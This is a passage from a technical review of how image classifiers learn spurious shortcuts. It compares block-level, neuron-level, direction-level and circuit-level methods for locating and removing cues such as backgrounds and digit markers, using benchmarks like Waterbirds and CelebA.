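DeiT-Ti has a much smaller gap of 14.1 points and encodes the digit much earlier. Blocks 1 and 2, its first six transformer layers, account for 80 percent.

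In a second test, Tsoy and Konstantinov ran the hybrids on images in which the digit always matched the class, so a network could score almost perfectly just by reading the digit. A VGG-11 with blocks 0 to 2 clean had an error of 0.3 percent, the same as the fully skewed network. Adding block 3 to the clean part raised the error to 2.4 percent, and adding block 4 raised it to 7.2 percent, the same as the clean network. Clean early blocks thus pass the digit along, and a clean VGG-11 loses it in blocks 3 and 4. Rane and colleagues found a similar pattern in a clean VGG-16, which kept information about the microscope lens in its early layers and dropped it near the end, although they studied a different cue with quite different methods.

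The encoding of background cues was less concentrated. With AdamW and the common skew on Waterbirds, block 3 accounted for 51.6 percent of the encoding in VGG-11 and 62.4 percent in ConvNeXt-T. In ResNet-18, the share rose steadily across the blocks to 35.4 percent in block 4. DeiT-Ti spread the encoding over blocks 1 to 4, with 19 to 30 percent in each. On CelebA, all four architectures encoded the cue mostly in block 4, with shares from 59 to 65 percent. This makes sense if recognising gender takes most of the network's depth, while recognising a digit in a fixed corner takes little. It also fits the probing results of Boland and colleagues, in which simpler cues appeared earlier. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the cue and deep layers mostly forget the core features, but on CelebA the "shallow" layers extend to the last block before the linear layer.

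They also calculated which experimental choices best explain the differences in these shares. Dataset alone explains 45.7 percent of the variance in encoding, and architecture explains 26.3 percent. For forgetting, the main factors are the optimizer, at 33.5 percent, and the skew frequency, at 21.0 percent. The paper's combined figures are inconsistent. The introduction gives 87.0 percent of the variance in encoding for dataset and architecture together, and 62.3 percent in forgetting for skew frequency and optimizer, while the results section gives 83.8 and 57.0 percent. Both pairs are still in the November 2025 version. Both exceed the sums of the separate factors, presumably because they include interactions, and they agree about which factors matter.

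Pretraining also affects which blocks carry the shortcut. When Tsoy and Konstantinov trained the networks from scratch, the strong digit's largest share in VGG-11 moved from block 3 to block 4. In DeiT-Ti, 75.3 percent of the encoding of the weak digit was in block 0, before any attention layer. The gaps were also larger. For example, ResNet-18's error with the strong digit rose from 7.0 to 48.4 percent. A map of blocks from a fine-tuned network is therefore a poor guide to the same architecture trained from scratch.

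### Why single-block shares do not add up

The shares above depend on adding blocks in order, starting from the input. Tsoy and Konstantinov also tested each block alone. For encoding, they kept one block clean, let the other five learn from skewed data, and measured how much of the gap closed. On CIFAR-10 with the strong digit, the six results sum to about 151 percent for DeiT-Ti and about 144 percent for ResNet-18.

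The percentages can add up to more than 100 because the blocks work in series. Suppose the digit reaches the output only if blocks 3 and 4 both learn to pass it on. Making either one clean closes the whole gap, so each receives 100 percent and the total is 200 percent.

Single-block forgetting has the opposite problem, because the hybrid has only one skewed block and the other five learn from clean data and can compensate for it. The six contributions sum to about 3 percent in DeiT-Ti and 11 percent in ResNet-18, although both networks lose a lot of accuracy when every block is skewed. The same asymmetry appears when an image contains two cues and either one is enough.

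The most extreme case is block 4 of VGG-11 on CelebA. It accounts for 60.0 percent of encoding when blocks are added in order, but −73.3 percent when tested alone, because a network with only block 4 clean makes more errors than the fully skewed one (32.5 against 21.3 percent). That network still uses the cue, since its error is only 0.5 percent on images where gender always goes with hair colour. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that a clean block 4 is badly suited to passing on the cue, so the other blocks mix it with core features and damage them. Whatever the cause, a block's importance depends on what the other blocks have learned, and testing single blocks can mislead about which part of the network matters most.

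No single block reached 100 percent on either measure. The researchers concluded that shortcut learning is distributed through the network, even where one block has a clear majority of the ordered shares.

### Forgetting and the last layer

Forgetting looks similar in all four architectures. The final linear layer accounts for 76 to 81 percent of it on CIFAR-10 with the strong digit, 67 to 80 percent on Waterbirds, and 67 to 88 percent on CelebA. Most of the remainder is in block 4.

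The last layer can account for most of the forgetting, even though a single linear layer has few features to forget, because its share includes all the error removed by training only that layer on clean data. In VGG-11 with the strong digit, blocks 0 to 4 account for about a quarter of forgetting. So keeping those five blocks from the skewed network and training only the last layer on clean data gives an error of about 18 percent, compared with 52.4 percent for the skewed network. The core features are still largely present in the last layer's input, but a last layer trained on skewed data gives them too little weight.

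The same calculation gives a more surprising result for block 3. It accounts for 72.3 percent of VGG-11's encoding, but blocks 0 to 3 together account for only 3 percent of the forgetting. Block 3 therefore does the most to make the digit available while still supplying nearly all the information needed to recognise the object.

The name "forgetting" is therefore misleading for the last layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov define another measure, spurious feature amplification, as the drop in error when a set of blocks is trained on clean data on top of blocks trained on skewed data. For the last layer alone, amplification equals its share of forgetting multiplied by the gap. The figure cannot show whether the layer gives too little weight to the object or too much to the digit.

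A more reliable cue shifts the effect further towards the output. In DeiT-Ti with AdamW, the last layer's share was 63.7 percent with the rare skew and 80.6 percent with the common skew. With SGD, the shares were 71.6 and 84.5 percent. When the digit gives the right answer on nearly every training image, training has few errors left to correct, so there is little pressure on the last layer to use anything else.

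The features that reach the last layer are not always the best ones available, though. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, questioned the common practice of repairing a network by retraining only its last layer. They froze published ResNets and Vision Transformers and trained linear classifiers on the intermediate layers. When they trained these classifiers on images from the shifted test distribution, the best intermediate layer of a ResNet beat the usual input to the last layer by 16.8 points on digits whose colour had correlated with the label. On a version of CelebA with several cues, worst-group accuracy was 6.3 points higher. For a Vision Transformer on the coloured digits, the gain was only 1.1 points. The ResNet results are consistent with the smaller share of forgetting in block 4, where some core information disappears before the last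 layer can use it.

### Remedies aimed at particular layers

If a block's share of encoding or forgetting is meaningful, it should help predict the effect of changing how that block learns. Tsoy and Konstantinov tested this on DeiT-Ti, ResNet-18 and VGG-11, with the common skew on all three datasets. They retrained each network on skewed data, raising or lowering the learning rate of one block, or of two neighbouring blocks, by a factor of three. They did the same with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, using a factor of ten. They also froze every block but one after a short period of training. Then they fitted a regression that used the encoding and forgetting shares to predict the accuracy each change recovered.

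| Change to the block | Variance explained (R²) | Do the shares help to predict the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | 0.36 | yes |
| Lower learning rate | 0.54 | yes |
| Freezing all other blocks | 0.32 | yes |
| Higher weight decay | 0.07 | no |
| Lower weight decay | 0.05 | no |

According to the coefficients, a lower learning rate tended to help more in blocks with a large share of encoding and less in blocks with a large share of forgetting, as one would expect, and a higher rate did the reverse. A block that learns slowly stays closer to its ImageNet weights, so it probably picks up less of the cue. The regression also includes squares and products of the shares, which makes the individual coefficients hard to interpret. All the weight decay coefficients were close to zero, which suggests that changing weight decay in one or two blocks hardly affected the shortcut, so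 there was little to predict.

The evidence is modest because the 99 learning-rate results in each direction come from only nine combinations of network and dataset, and the R² values measure how well the regression fits those same results. Nobody tested whether the shares can guide the choice of remedy for a new network. Since the shares vary so much with dataset and architecture, Tsoy and Konstantinov recommend choosing layer-wise remedies for each case and doubt that a general method exists.

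Boland and colleagues addressed the same problem by guiding several layers at once. They trained a teacher network on images without the cue, one fifth of the original data. A ResNet-18 student then learned from the biased images, with an extra penalty whenever its probes disagreed with the teacher's. They measured bias as the difference in detection rate between images in which the cue agreed with the diagnosis and images in which it did not. On X-rays with a square in a fixed place, this difference was 0.662 when only the final outputs were trained to match the teacher's, 0.079 when five intermediate layers were included, and 0.083 with all 17. With the noise cue, it was 0.831 for the final outputs alone and 0.377 for five layers.

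These results need not contradict the large recovery from the last layer in Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments, because the two treatments differ. In the hybrids, the last layer learned from clean images. Boland and colleagues' student trained only on images that rewarded use of the cue, and guidance at the output alone had to counteract that. Boland and colleagues also picked the five layers at random in each pass through the data, so their experiment shows that guidance inside the network helps, but not which layers need it.

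### From a block to its channels

Tsoy and Konstantinov's method requires a known cue and a version of the dataset in which the cue is unrelated to the label. It also requires training many networks, so it cannot audit a finished classifier whose training data are unavailable. The fine-tuning experiments alone took about 790 hours of computing on data-centre GPUs. The networks were also small. DeiT-Ti has about 6 million weights, compared with about 86 million in ViT-B/16.

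A block is also much larger than a circuit. Block 3 of VGG-11 has two convolutional layers with 512 channels each, so its 72.3 percent share narrows the search to 1,024 channels. The share does not show which of them respond to the digit, or whether ten or several hundred do. In DeiT-Ti, blocks 1 and 2 contain 18 of the network's 36 attention heads, along with six MLPs.

The shares also measure something different from ablation. The skewed blocks in a hybrid adapt to clean neighbours throughout training, so they differ from the blocks of the original skewed network. Ablating block 3 in the original network, or replacing its activations with those from an image with another digit, could have an effect on the score quite different from 72.3 percent.

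## Ranking single channels, neurons and directions

To narrow a block down to a circuit, researchers score its units one by one. A useful score is high for a channel that responds to a lake and raises the "waterbird" logit, and low for one that detects the bird. Researchers have scored units by which part of the image they respond to, how much accuracy the network loses without them, and how active they are on misclassified images.

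### Scoring neurons by where they respond

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, scored the neurons of the penultimate layer, which feed the final linear layer. For each neuron and image, they made a Grad-CAM heatmap of the regions that drive the neuron and kept only the pixels above a brightness threshold. They then counted how many of those pixels fell inside a mask marking the spurious cue:

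neuron spurious score = average over images of (bright pixels inside the mask / all bright pixels)

If a heatmap has 200 bright pixels and 150 of them lie on the cue, that image contributes 0.75. A neuron scores 0 if its bright regions never touch the cue or if it has no bright regions. Le and colleagues averaged over 50 random training images and called scores below 0.2 low and above 0.7 high. The method needs a mask of the cue for each of these images, so the auditor must already know the cue.

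The formula is the same for convolutional networks and Vision Transformers, but the heatmaps have different meanings. In a ResNet, a penultimate neuron is the average of one channel of the last convolutional layer, so its heatmap at that layer is essentially the channel's activation map. In a ViT, the neuron belongs to the class token, so its heatmap has to come from the patch tokens that passed information to that token.

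Le and colleagues fine-tuned three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt) and two Vision Transformers (ViT-B/16 and DeiT) on Waterbirds and on ISIC, a set of skin-lesion photographs. In ISIC, 47 percent of the benign training images show a coloured calibration patch beside the lesion, and none of the malignant ones do. For testing, they inserted patches into malignant images. Worst-group accuracy across the five networks ranged from 46 to 70 percent on Waterbirds and from 12 to 42 percent on ISIC.

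They found that neuron scores in ResNet-18 on ISIC ranged from 0 to 0.8. Neurons at the two ends of this range consistently responded to the patch or to the lesion, while those in the middle switched between the two from image to image. In ViT-B/16, the scores ranged only from about 0.1 to 0.4, so no neuron came near the threshold for a high score.

The ViT apparently still represented the cue strongly, but across the whole layer rather than in dedicated neurons. In Le and colleagues' two-dimensional plots of penultimate-layer activations, ResNet-18 separated the classes, and images with the same cue formed clusters within each class. In ViT-B/16, images with the same cue lay together even when they belonged to different classes.

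They attribute the ViT's low scores to attention, which lets each neuron draw on the entire image. That explanation fits ISIC, where the patch covers a small area, but not Waterbirds, where the mask is the whole background. If three quarters of an image is background, a heatmap spread evenly over the image scores 0.75, yet the ViT's average on Waterbirds was 0.14. Either the heat fell mostly on the birds, or many heatmaps were empty and counted as 0. Because an evenly spread heatmap scores higher when the cue is larger, scores from different datasets are not comparable.

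The score can also miss a neuron that responds to the cue's outline. In one example, a neuron that seemed to detect the patch's edge scored low because most of the heat lay just outside the patch.

### Why removing the highest scorers helps so little

A neuron that responds to the cue may have little effect on the prediction. Le and colleagues tested this in the ISIC ResNet-18 by zeroing the final-layer weights of all neurons with scores above 0.7. Accuracy on the worst group, malignant lesions with a patch, rose from 37 to 40 percent. After they retrained the final layer on data balanced across the groups, worst-group accuracy was 56 percent with those neurons removed and 51 percent with them in place.

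They then tried deep feature reweighting, which retrains the final layer on group-balanced images and drives many of its weights to zero. It improved performance on the worst group far more, but the average spurious score barely changed.

| Network and dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Final-layer weights set to zero | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
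| ResNet-18, ISIC | 37% | 71% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 46% | 82% | 52% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| ViT-B/16, ISIC | 16% | 76% | 89% | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 66% | 86% | 37% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

So the retrained layer did not single out the neurons that responded to the cue. Le and colleagues conclude that it combined the neurons differently but left the shortcut in the representation.

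A neuron that responds only to the cue can be worth keeping. Suppose neuron A outputs 1 for a waterbird plus 1 for a water background, and neuron B outputs 1 for a water background and 0 otherwise. B would have a perfect spurious score. But a final layer with weight 1 on A and −1 on B computes A − B, which is 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird on either background. Removing B leaves only A, which cannot distinguish a waterbird on land from a landbird on water. The shortcut in this network depends on how the final layer weights A and B together, so no ranking of single neurons will find it.

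### Removing channels and measuring each group

Le and colleagues computed their neuron score only for the penultimate layer. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, searched all the convolutional channels of a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. They ranked the channels in two ways:

- By gradient: for each of the four groups, they computed how steeply the group's loss changes with the weights of each channel, and took the channels with the largest gradients. This ranking requires group labels.
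- By weight size: they took the channels whose weights have the largest norm. This ranking uses no images or labels and is the same for every group.

They set the weights of the top one, two or three channels to zero and recorded the absolute change in each group's accuracy on the training images. With the gradient ranking, the largest change was 11.96 points in the minority groups and 2.15 points in the majority groups. Giving the selected channels small random weights had about the same effect as zeroing them. Adding random noise to the existing weights had a smaller effect, but it also mainly affected the minority groups.

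You et al. call these channels critical neurons. They propose that a few channels memorise the exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, while the rest of the network handles the majority. They call this spurious memorization and argue that it explains why the network does worse on new images from the minority groups.

### Do these channels hold the shortcut or the exceptions?

If a channel carries the shortcut by adding to the landbird score whenever there is land in the picture, removing it should help the network classify waterbirds on land. In You and colleagues' experiments, removing the channels lowered training accuracy on the minority groups in nearly every setting. The channels were helping the network classify those groups, so they are poor candidates for a shortcut circuit.

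Accuracy on new images supports the idea of memorisation, though not in every case. Zeroing the three channels with the largest weights changed accuracy on waterbirds on land by 10.72 points in the training set and 0.31 points in the test set. For landbirds on water, however, the changes were 1.63 and 2.17 points. The effect also varied erratically with the number of channels zeroed. For landbirds on water, zeroing one, two, three and five channels changed training accuracy by 4.90, 3.07, 1.63 and 20.72 points.

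The contrast between 11.96 and 2.15 points also looks less striking when counted in images. By the group sizes in *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025), 11.96 points is 22 of the 184 landbirds on water. The 2.15 points are about 75 landbirds on land or 23 waterbirds on water, so at least as many majority images changed. The 10.72 points for waterbirds on land are six birds.

The starting accuracies also affect how many predictions change. Before any channel was removed, the network correctly classified about 97 percent of training images in each majority group, but only 47.83 percent of landbirds on water and 69.64 percent of waterbirds on land. Removing a channel changes a prediction only if it pushes the image's score across the boundary between the classes. When a group's accuracy is near 50 percent, many of its images probably lie close to that boundary, so a small disturbance can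 change many predictions, while at 97 percent most images lie safely on the correct side.

Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, partly correct for this. If the changes are falls in accuracy, going from 47.83 to 35.87 percent lowers the log-odds by 0.49, and going from 97.34 to 95.19 percent lowers them by 0.61, so the majority group changed more on this scale. But for the three channels with the largest weights, the log-odds fell by 0.47 for waterbirds on land, 0.31 for landbirds on land and 0.11 for waterbirds on water. The minority groups may still be more sensitive, but by much less than the raw percentages suggest.

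The memorisation account is plausible for other reasons too. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) likewise holds that one simple rule covers most images and that the network fits the rest individually. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, showed how this can happen in a linear classifier. Training such a classifier tends to favour small weights, and a feature with a large spread needs only a small weight to separate the classes. Suppose the core feature is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and the spurious one is +5 or −5. The spurious feature then needs only a fifth of the weight to push a score equally far from the boundary, so its squared weight is 1/25 as large.

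They generated 1,000 training examples of this kind, with the spurious feature matching the class 90 percent of the time, and added many pure noise features. With standard training, the classifier relied heavily on the spurious feature and used the noise features to fit the exceptions. Adding more noise features made it worse on new examples where the correlation did not hold. Whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has the same spread, removed most of the problem. If a real network does something similar, removing the units that fit the exceptions would lower training accuracy on the minority groups but have little effect on new images, and the network would still use the shortcut.

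### Fine-tuning against the critical channels

You et al. also used the critical channels to improve the network. At the start of each fine-tuning epoch, they copied the network and removed the top 0.01 percent of channels from the copy, which is two or three channels in a ResNet-50. They gave the network and its copy two altered versions of the same image and trained them to produce similar features, with an added loss for the correct label. This is meant to stop the network from relying on a few channels to handle the exceptions.

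On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by 16.87 points for the ResNet-50, from 64.0 to 80.9 percent, and by 23.83 points for ViT-Small, from 52.7 to 76.5 percent. The gains on CelebA were 10.77 and 9.45 points. In the ViT, the units were individual neurons rather than channels.

The gains depend on the loss and the length of fine-tuning, however. With a standard cross-entropy loss for the labels instead of a squared-error loss, the gain for the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds was 7.32 points. With ten epochs of fine-tuning instead of twenty, worst-group accuracy ended 9 points lower than before fine-tuning. You et al. varied the losses, the timing and the number of channels, but did not repeat the procedure with randomly chosen channels, so the improvement may come from the extra training on altered image pairs and not from the choice of channels. They also picked the final version by its worst-group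 accuracy on validation images, so the procedure needs group labels for those images.

### Neurons that are active on mistakes

Another way to score a neuron uses the network's own mistakes and needs no mask or group labels. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, compute for each penultimate neuron and each class:

spuriousness = median activity on misclassified images of the class − median activity on correctly classified ones

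NeuronTune marks a neuron as biased for a class if its value for that class is positive, meaning that the neuron is more active on the images of that class that the network misclassifies than on those it gets right. If a network relies on backgrounds, the waterbirds it misclassifies are mostly on land, so a neuron that detects land has a positive value for waterbirds. A neuron that detects water has a negative value for waterbirds but a positive one for landbirds, because the misclassified landbirds are mostly on water. NeuronTune zeroes all neurons that are biased for at least one class and retrains the final layer without them.

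The images used for scoring have to be new to the network. When NeuronTune scored neurons on validation images, worst-group accuracy reached 92.2 percent on Waterbirds and 83.1 percent on CelebA. When it scored them on training images, which the network may have memorised, accuracy was 78.0 and 58.5 percent. Retraining the final layer in the same way without removing any neurons gave 82.7 and 53.9 percent, so removing the neurons chosen on validation images helped considerably, especially on CelebA.

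The score doesn't show why a neuron is more active on misclassified images. Landbirds with duck-like bills may also be misclassified, and if there are enough of them, a neuron that detects such bills will be more active on misclassified landbirds than on correctly classified ones. NeuronTune would then remove this neuron, even though it detects a core feature of waterbirds. Zheng and colleagues describe a biased neuron as one with high activity for the wrong classes, and they avoid claiming that it represents only spurious features.

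### Directions that explain part of a class score

If several neurons share a cue, the natural unit is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for spurious directions in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50. They multiplied each of the layer's 2,048 activations by its weight in the class score, so that the products plus a constant add up to the score. They then applied principal component analysis to these products, using only training images of that class. This finds the direction in which the products vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. The class score becomes a sum:

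score for the class = constant + contribution of component 1 + contribution of component 2 + …

Different components often respond to different subsets of the class's images. For hummingbirds, the second component responded to bird feeders, which were visible in 15 percent of the training images.

The search needs class labels and a person to inspect the results. Neuhaus and colleagues used a network trained to resist adversarial examples, because optimising an image for such a network produces recognisable objects instead of noise. For each class, they took the 128 components with the largest variation and, starting from plain grey, generated an image to maximise each one. They kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. For each component, a person then looked at the generated image, the five training images with the largest contributions, and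 heatmaps. A component counted as spurious if all of these pointed to something other than the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, the search had found 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

An earlier method examined the five most important neurons of each class. For hummingbirds, these neurons responded to similar images, and none revealed the feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues applied their method to the same network and found more varied components, one of which revealed the feeder.

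SpuFix corrects the network by subtracting a spurious component's contribution whenever it is positive. It was tested on 75 photographs collected for each of 100 spurious features, showing the feature without the object, such as a feeder without a hummingbird. The score is how often the network gives a real image of the class a higher probability for that class than one of these photographs, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. SpuFix raised the average score of the original ResNet-50 from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 57.4 to 56.8 percent.

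To correct another network, SpuFix finds the direction in that network's penultimate layer that varies most closely with the original component over the same training images. This needs no new labels, but the gains were smaller than for the original ResNet-50. The average rose from 0.850 to 0.859 for a ViT-B and from 0.803 to 0.819 for ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network. Both networks had less of a problem to begin with, partly because of how the researchers chose the photographs. They ranked candidates by the original ResNet-50's own component and kept those that at least two of four networks, including that ResNet-50, had misclassified.

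Whether principal components reveal a cue also depends on how common it is. A cue that appears in every training image of a class does not vary within the class, so it ends up in the constant term and no component reveals it. A cue that is either present or absent has variance p(1 − p), where p is the share of the class's images that contain it. This is 0.13 for a cue in 15 percent of images but only 0.05 for one in 95 percent, such as the water behind waterbirds. The method is therefore better suited to finding feeders than backgrounds that nearly always appear with the class.

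### Learning a shared shortcut subspace

ShortcutProbe (Zheng et al.) learns directions from a network's mistakes. It needs class-labelled images that were not used for training, but no group labels and no person to inspect the directions. For each class, it collects images that the network assigns to the class, both correctly and by mistake. If the network labels both a duck on a lake and a sparrow on a lake as waterbirds, the two images probably share something that the network uses as evidence.

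To find shortcuts, ShortcutProbe learns a small set of directions (two for Waterbirds) and projects each image's activations onto the space they span. It adjusts the directions until the final layer makes the same predictions from the projections alone as from the full activations, with a penalty for projections that are too far from the full activations. It then retrains the final layer to classify the full activations correctly while making its predictions from the projections as wrong as possible.

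On Waterbirds, the images closest to one learned direction had land backgrounds, and those closest to the other had water backgrounds. On CelebA, one direction corresponded to men and the other to women. In both cases, the method found the known cue without labels for it.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence that the directions are right. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, Zheng and colleagues replaced the learned directions with random ones, and the method still worked better than with no directions. On Waterbirds, retraining the final layer on the same validation images with class labels reached 90.3 percent accuracy on the worst group, against 90.8 percent for ShortcutProbe. The Waterbirds validation images are evenly split between land and water within each class, so retraining on them breaks the correlation between class and background even without group labels. The CelebA validation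 set is unbalanced, with 2,874 blond women and only 182 blond men. There, the same retraining reached 72.2 percent and ShortcutProbe 83.4 percent, so the CelebA result is more informative.

### Testing concepts with a gradient step

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, split a layer's activations into about ten directions per class, which they call concepts, and score each one. They cut images that the network assigns to the class into patches, then look for concepts whose weighted sums reproduce the patches' activations. Both the concepts and their weights must be zero or positive, so concepts cannot cancel each other.

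The score needs class labels and a set of held-out images with some mistakes. For each mistake, Vitry and colleagues change the activations by one gradient step in the direction that corrects the prediction, and check which concepts switch on or off. For the waterbird class, they count how often the step switches a concept on in waterbirds that the network missed, and how often it switches the concept off in landbirds that the network called waterbirds:

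bias score = ½ × (share of misses in which the concept switches on + share of false alarms in which it switches off)

Changes in the opposite direction are subtracted from each share. If the step adds "open water" to 70 percent of the missed waterbirds and removes it from 50 percent of the false alarms, the score is 0.6. A concept for the bird itself should change less, because the image of a missed waterbird still shows a bird.

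In a ResNet with two classes, everything after this layer is linear, so the correcting step points in the same direction for every image of a given class. In effect, a concept scores high if it counts towards the class, is absent from the misses and is present in the false alarms. A core feature could also score high if many of the missed birds lack it, for example because the bill is hidden from view.

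On Waterbirds, concepts scoring above 0.55 consistently responded to the background. Those for landbirds showed dense vegetation, and those for waterbirds showed open water. The results on CelebA were less clear, as the concepts seemed to respond to hair length, eye make-up or lips and correlated only weakly with the annotated gender. Vitry and colleagues suggest that gender is spread over the face, so no single patch-based concept can capture it.

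To test whether the network used these concepts, they removed every concept scoring above 0.55 from the activations, without retraining. The table compares the resulting worst-group accuracy with that of the two methods that retrain the final layer. None of the three methods uses group labels.

| Method | Network | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, before | CelebA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
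| NeuronTune | ResNet-50 | 72.6% | 92.2% | 47.2% | 83.1% |
| ShortcutProbe | ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 90.8% | 45.6% | 83.4% |
| ShortcutProbe | ViT-B/32 | 69.5% | 88.0% | 52.2% | 83.7% |
| Gradient probes | ResNet-18 (Waterbirds), ResNet-50 (CelebA) | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.4% | 53.8% |

The methods start up to 34 points apart on Waterbirds, so their gains can't be used to rank them. Gradient probes have the smallest gain on CelebA, but they also change the network the least, since they leave its weights as they were.

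Vitry and colleagues also tested whether the choice of concepts mattered by removing the same number at random. On Waterbirds, this lowered worst-group accuracy slightly, to 43.7 percent, whereas removing the high-scoring concepts had raised it to 63.8. On CelebA, random removal gave 45.4 percent on average, but with a spread of 17.9 points between runs, so the advantage of the chosen concepts is less certain there.

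On Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour usually goes with the digit, removing the high-scoring concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2 percent to between 15.0 and 30.4 percent, depending on which images the researchers used for scoring. Removing random concepts lowered it further, so the score had found concepts tied to colour. Vitry and colleagues suspect that these concepts also carried information about the digit's shape, which the network lost along with the colour.

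## Extracting a subnetwork from a convolutional network

Ranking channels one at a time leaves out the connections between them, and a shortcut may depend on how the network combines several channels. To find a connected subnetwork, researchers either trace which channels drive which others from layer to layer or learn a mask, a set of on/off switches that removes part of the network and leaves the rest running.

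### Tracing connections by hand

Olah and colleagues traced circuits in InceptionV1 by reading the weights between channels. A car detector in a middle layer combines channels from the previous layer that detect windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car signal spreads over several channels that mainly detect dogs. Another circuit, for dog heads, runs through four layers. Separate channels detect left-facing and right-facing heads and inhibit each other, and later channels respond to both.

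*Curve Circuits* (2021) tested a hand-traced circuit by rebuilding it in an artificial network, with weights set by hand to follow the rules found in InceptionV1's curve detectors. The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations much as the originals did.

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, and the weights alone don't show which channels matter for a particular set of images. A channel with a large weight into the next layer contributes nothing on images where it is inactive.

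### Tracing from a few example images

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, replaced the weights with a measure that depends on the images. The user supplies a few pictures of a concept, and the method scores every pair of channels in neighbouring layers:

attribution from m to n = average over the images of (activity of m × change in n per unit change in m)

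Suppose channel A has an activity of 4 and raises n by 0.5 per unit, while channel B has an activity of 0.1 and raises n by 3 per unit. A scores 2 and B scores 0.3, although B has the larger weight. The method, cross-layer attribution, then builds the circuit as follows:

1. In the first layer, choose the k channels with the highest total attribution to the whole next layer.
2. In each later layer, choose the k channels that receive the most attribution from the channels already chosen in the layer before.
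3. Go back through the layers and choose again, this time by attribution to the chosen channels in the layer after, then go forward again as in step 2.
4. Repeat step 3 until the choice stops changing.

Rajaram and colleagues first checked the method against the hand-traced car circuit. The method, run with k = 5 on 100 pictures of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, recovered all four channels of the original circuit and added others that also respond to cars.

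Their main test used a network whose intermediate concepts they knew. They built 20 classes out of pairs of ImageNet classes, such as a tabby cat beside pyjamas on a plain background, and fine-tuned InceptionV1 to recognise the pairs. They then looked for the tabby circuit using 25 pictures of tabbies alone. To test the circuit, they cut the connections between its channels in two neighbouring layers and left every other channel in the second layer at its original value.

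Cutting random circuits, or circuits chosen by weight size, hardly affected accuracy on the classes containing the concept. Cutting the most active channels reduced it, and cutting the circuits found by cross-layer attribution reduced it much more. The damage was also specific. When the researchers cut the sports-car circuit and showed the network a sports car beside a loafer, the network gave roughly equal probability to every class containing a loafer.

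The method has two limits that matter for finding shortcuts. The user must choose the number of channels per layer in advance, so the circuit includes unneeded channels in layers where the network uses few and omits needed ones where it uses many. The formula, as written, also gives a negative score to channels that inhibit the next layer, so the method will tend to overlook them. If a network used water mainly to suppress its landbird channels, the method could miss that path.

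Rajaram and colleagues did not test the method on a cue that was correlated with a label in training. Their closest experiment used text that misleads CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. They asked CLIP for the colour of traffic lights in pictures with the opposite colour written on them. It was right 3 percent of the time, far below the 50 percent expected from random guessing, so it was evidently reading the words. They then traced the circuit for written text from a sample of 50 images. Removing it, which took out 6 percent of the connections in one layer, raised accuracy to 87 percent. This setting came from a sweep over three layers and a range of circuit sizes.

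An auditor could try the same on Waterbirds with a few dozen pictures of lakes. But attribution measures a channel's effect on the next layer, not on the class score, so the method would return the channels that detect lakes whether or not the network relies on them to classify birds. Only ablation or patching with paired images would show whether it does.

### Learning which filters to keep

The other approach starts from pruning, which means removing parts of a trained network. Engineers mostly prune networks to make them smaller and faster. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) credits Hamblin and colleagues (2022) with using pruning to automate the search for visual circuits. Pruning evaluates the remaining network as a whole, so it can keep two channels that are useful only together.

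De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, used pruning to look for a subnetwork that relies less on a spurious cue. Their method, BISE, never changes the original weights. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the network and put a gate after each filter. An open gate passes the filter's output on unchanged, and a closed one replaces it with zero. Each gate has one trainable number, which starts at 0, and the gate closes if that number becomes negative.
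2. Attach an auxiliary head, a single linear layer, to the activations that feed the final classifier. Train it to predict the cue, such as the background colour.
3. Run training images through the gated network and compute a loss with two parts: the classification error, reweighted as described below, and a penalty for how much the head's guesses reveal about the true cue.
4. Adjust the gates to lower this loss, while training the head to predict the cue as well as it can. A gate's on/off step has no useful slope, so BISE computes the adjustments as if the gate were smooth.
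5. Every ten epochs, halve a temperature that makes the gates commit more firmly, and give the head extra training. Stop once the temperature, which starts at 1, falls below 0.001. This takes 100 epochs.

The reweighting keeps the gates from simply preserving the shortcut, which works well on the biased training images. With C classes and a share ρ of images in which the cue agrees with the label, the weights are:

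image that agrees: 1 / (C × ρ)
image that disagrees: (C − 1) / (C × (1 − ρ))

For ten classes and ρ = 0.99, an image whose colour agrees with its digit gets a weight of 0.101, and one whose colour disagrees gets a weight of 90. The images that disagree make up 1 percent of the data but carry 90 percent of the total weight, the same share they would have if every digit appeared equally often in all ten colours.

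BISE computes the penalty only on the exceptions, because on the other images the cue and the label coincide, so penalizing information about the cue would also penalize information about the class. The head gives an upper limit on what the classifier can learn about the cue only if the head predicts the cue perfectly, and De Moura Matos and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot always ensure this.

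### Results, including the failures

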